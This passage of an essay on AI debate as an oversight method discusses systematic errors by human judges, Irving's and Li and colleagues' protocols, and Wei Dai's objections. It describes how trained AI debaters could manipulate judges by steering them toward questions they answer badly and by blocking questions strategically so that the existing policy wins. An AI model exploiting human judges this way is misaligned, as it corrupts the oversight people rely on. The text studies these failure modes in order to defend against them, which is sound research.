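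Bob's rule would be far too long to write down, because it has to cover every question that might come up. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. The organiser asks Cliff about each question separately and resets him every time, so he can't adjust his rejections during the debate. Irving acknowledges that Cliff would have to think out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

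Some arguments pass this test much more easily than others. If all five judgments in Alice's case must be right, Bob can defeat it by overturning one, but if any three are enough, he has to overturn three. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol with a similar requirement. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and she loses at once if Bob shows that her case is too sensitive to errors in them.

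In an example from Li and colleagues, Alice claims that most of 99 research papers support a conclusion. If she counts 50 supporting papers, one mistake would leave her without a majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. If she counts 66 and the majority claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a mistake by checking one paper at random. They consider it natural to distrust an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgments and would fail if one of them were wrong.

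Moral arguments often depend on a single judgment. Bob's case for reserving beds may rest on the judgment that a city owes more to its own residents, and Alice's on the judgment that need matters more than belonging. Either could add further reasons, but five reasons that share an assumption about belonging will all fail if that assumption is wrong, so counting them separately would make the case look more robust than it is.

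Like earlier formal analyses of debate, Li and colleagues' protocol assumes the judge is right about the final small claim, so it protects only against false claims by Alice. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which introduced an earlier protocol for the same class of problems, leaves systematic errors in human input to future work. Irving's proposal addresses those errors, but it is a theoretical sketch and reports no experiment.

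### When debaters choose the questions

The main weakness of Irving's proposal is that the share of errors depends on which questions judges receive. Suppose morally charged questions make up 2% of the questions people ordinarily answer, and people get half of them wrong. These questions add only 1 percentage point to the overall error rate (0.02 × 0.5), well within an allowance of 2%. But if debaters steer debates until 40% of the questions that reach judges are morally charged, those questions add 20 points (0.4 × 0.5), although nobody's judgment has become worse. If the debaters also learn which morally charged questions people answer worst, and the error rate on them rises to 90%, they add 36 points (0.4 × 0.9).

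Irving recognises this problem. He distinguishes the natural distribution of questions, meaning those people normally receive, from the induced distribution, meaning those that trained debaters produce. He points out that a low error rate on the first doesn't make a debate safe. The organiser has to decide which distribution to use when she measures Bob's allowance, and in this example neither choice works well:

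| Bob may overturn 2% of | What he can do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Overturn every charged answer, since charged questions are only 2% of ordinary ones | False cases that need a charged answer lose, but so do sound ones |
| Questions that reach judges | Overturn 2 answers in 100, when at least 20 are wrong | False cases can survive |

The AI safety writer Wei Dai raised the problem in the first row in a comment on Irving's post. He imagined replacing the human judge with an oracle that can always determine whether a computer program will eventually stop. Any one program is related to only a tiny fraction of all possible programs, so Bob could overturn every answer relevant to it and stay within his allowance. Wei Dai asked whether he had understood the rule correctly, but Irving's reply didn't address this. If Wei Dai was right, the protocol would give no verdict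 on many unusual questions. That is safer than giving wrong verdicts, but people most need help with unusual questions.

The organiser could instead raise the allowance in the second row to 20%. Bob could then correct all the errors on charged questions, but Alice's case would have to hold even after losing any fifth of the answers, and few moral arguments would meet that requirement. Debaters could also respond by steering more questions into the charged area.

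A better response is to limit how often debaters can steer judges towards charged questions. The organiser can always find out which questions reach judges from the trained debaters' behaviour. If judges get a share *e* of charged questions wrong, an error allowance of ε means that charged questions can make up at most ε / *e* of the total. With an allowance of 5% and an error rate of 50%, the organiser should cap charged questions at 10%, or lower if judges also make mistakes on other questions. This could work for a debate about waiting times in which moral questions are a distraction, but not when the deciding question is itself moral, such as whether need matters more than belonging.

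### Can anyone measure the error share?

Wei Dai's main objection was that experiments can't verify ε, because many of the questions have no answer key for counting the judges' mistakes.

Irving's first reply was that using more resources, such as teams with more expertise and time, sometimes produces more accurate answers. Comparing these with ordinary judges' answers would give some idea of ε, provided the organiser also knows the relevant distribution of questions, which he admitted is hard. His second reply, which he conceded "isn't amazing", was to set ε by what the system can tolerate. A developer would raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it slightly.

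The first reply helps only partly with values. Suppose ordinary judges and a slower panel disagree on 4% of questions, and the panel is right each time. If both groups share a prejudice that gives them the wrong answer on another 10%, the organiser will measure an error rate of 4% when the true rate is 14%. The measured rate is a minimum, so she should set the allowance well above it. Buhl and colleagues see similar limits to testing judges. Accuracy in mathematics may not carry over to questions without known answers, and researchers can check judges only for biases they already know about.

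The second reply is less useful for questions about values. A developer of a research assistant can see when a stricter allowance stops it from producing useful research. Someone running debates about shelter policy has no comparable sign of progress, and might adjust the allowance ε until the debates produced verdicts she liked. She should therefore choose ε before she sees any verdicts and not change it afterward.

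A single error rate may also be too simple. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that people err more when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and that manipulation can push their errors in a predictable direction. An organiser could estimate separate error rates for calm factual questions and charged ones, and recheck the charged answers when most of them favour the same debater.

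### Three positions on moral error

Both Irving's proposal and Wei Dai's objection assume that judges can be wrong. People who disagree about what a moral error is will also disagree about how far an organiser should rely on debate.

On one view, a judge errs when she gives an answer that she would withdraw on reflection. ε is then the share of answers that judges would withdraw, which can be defined without an answer key. An organiser who accepts this view should estimate that share by asking a sample of judges again under better conditions, using the tests of reflection described earlier. She should then act only on verdicts that would stay the same even if that share of the answers changed.

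Critics reply that debaters can steer reflection too. A judge who spends a week thinking about Alice's trillion people may become more convinced, because each new step seems to follow from the last. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also doubts whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. It quotes the economist Robert Sugden's point that a person isn't a perfectly rational being inside an "error-prone psychological shell".

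These critics disagree about what to trust instead. Some would trust strong intuitions over long arguments. In their view, if a grand theory implies that a society should kill a whole class of people, most people's horror is better evidence than the theory. Others answer that intuitions developed in a narrow range of situations and are least reliable in new ones. Without settling this dispute, an organiser can keep debaters out of the period of reflection and act only when judges' reasoning and their considered intuitions support the same verdict. When the two conflict, she should treat the question as open. This will sometimes delay action on a correct but unfamiliar moral idea, so she should record the argument and return to it later.

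A third position is that debate shouldn't settle some questions, however good the judges are. The people who will live with a shelter policy may have a right to decide it through their council, and a well-argued verdict from a panel of strangers doesn't replace that right. Buhl and colleagues also leave value judgements out of their proposal, but because they want questions on which people have less systematic bias. An organiser who takes this third position can still use debate to check facts and collect the strongest considerations on each side, but should then pass the moral choice, without a recommendation, to whoever has the authority to make it.

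These positions are compatible. A judge can recognize on reflection that a jibe is a bad reason, even in a debate whose central question the council should still decide. The second position is the most persuasive about unusual arguments, because nobody has shown that a judge's reflection stays reliable when a capable system has searched for ways to mislead it.

### When to abstain

Abstaining is often the safest choice. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that if a system recognises that a question depends on disagreements between people, it can choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or leave the question to further human deliberation. The paper contrasts this with a driver whose brakes have failed and who must swerve immediately. Most long-term decisions allow more time.

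But postponing the city's decision about shelter beds also does harm, because the existing rule stays in force and leaves someone sleeping outside or waiting longer. A small trial that the city can end may be better than either a permanent rule or no decision. For instance, the city could open ten beds to newcomers for three months and publish what happens to waiting times.

The organiser can work out how confident she needs to be. Suppose acting on a good verdict gains *G* compared with leaving things as they are, and acting on a bad one loses *L*. Acting is worthwhile on average only if the chance that the verdict is good is above

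*L* / (*G* + *L*)

The threshold is 50% for a trial that could do about as much harm as good, and 90% for a permanent rule that could do nine times as much harm as good. An organiser who puts the chance at 80% should therefore accept the trial and reject the permanent rule. *G* and *L* are themselves value judgments, so she should ask people from both camps to estimate them and be cautious if their answers lead to different decisions. Even a policy that is easy to repeal can have irreversible effects, as when someone refused a bed dies of cold.

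Similarly, Buhl and colleagues would rely on debate training for AI systems only in low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do little damage before the developer retrains the system. A city using debate to assign individual shelter places might meet this condition if staff could correct mistakes the same evening. Using debate to decide whether to demolish the shelter would not meet it, because a demolition can't be reversed.

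In training, the organiser can abstain by giving neither debater a reward when a verdict depends on a question that people are likely to answer badly. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block such questions, which is a simpler version of Bob's right to overturn answers. But debaters could abuse this, because every abstention leaves the current rule in place. If that rule favours residents, Bob gains by blocking questions whenever he is losing. Alice has the same incentive if it favours newcomers. The organiser should limit how many questions each debater can block and compare how often abstentions favour each side. If abstentions mostly protect the existing policy, she should send the question to the council with both cases attached, so that the policy doesn't win by default.
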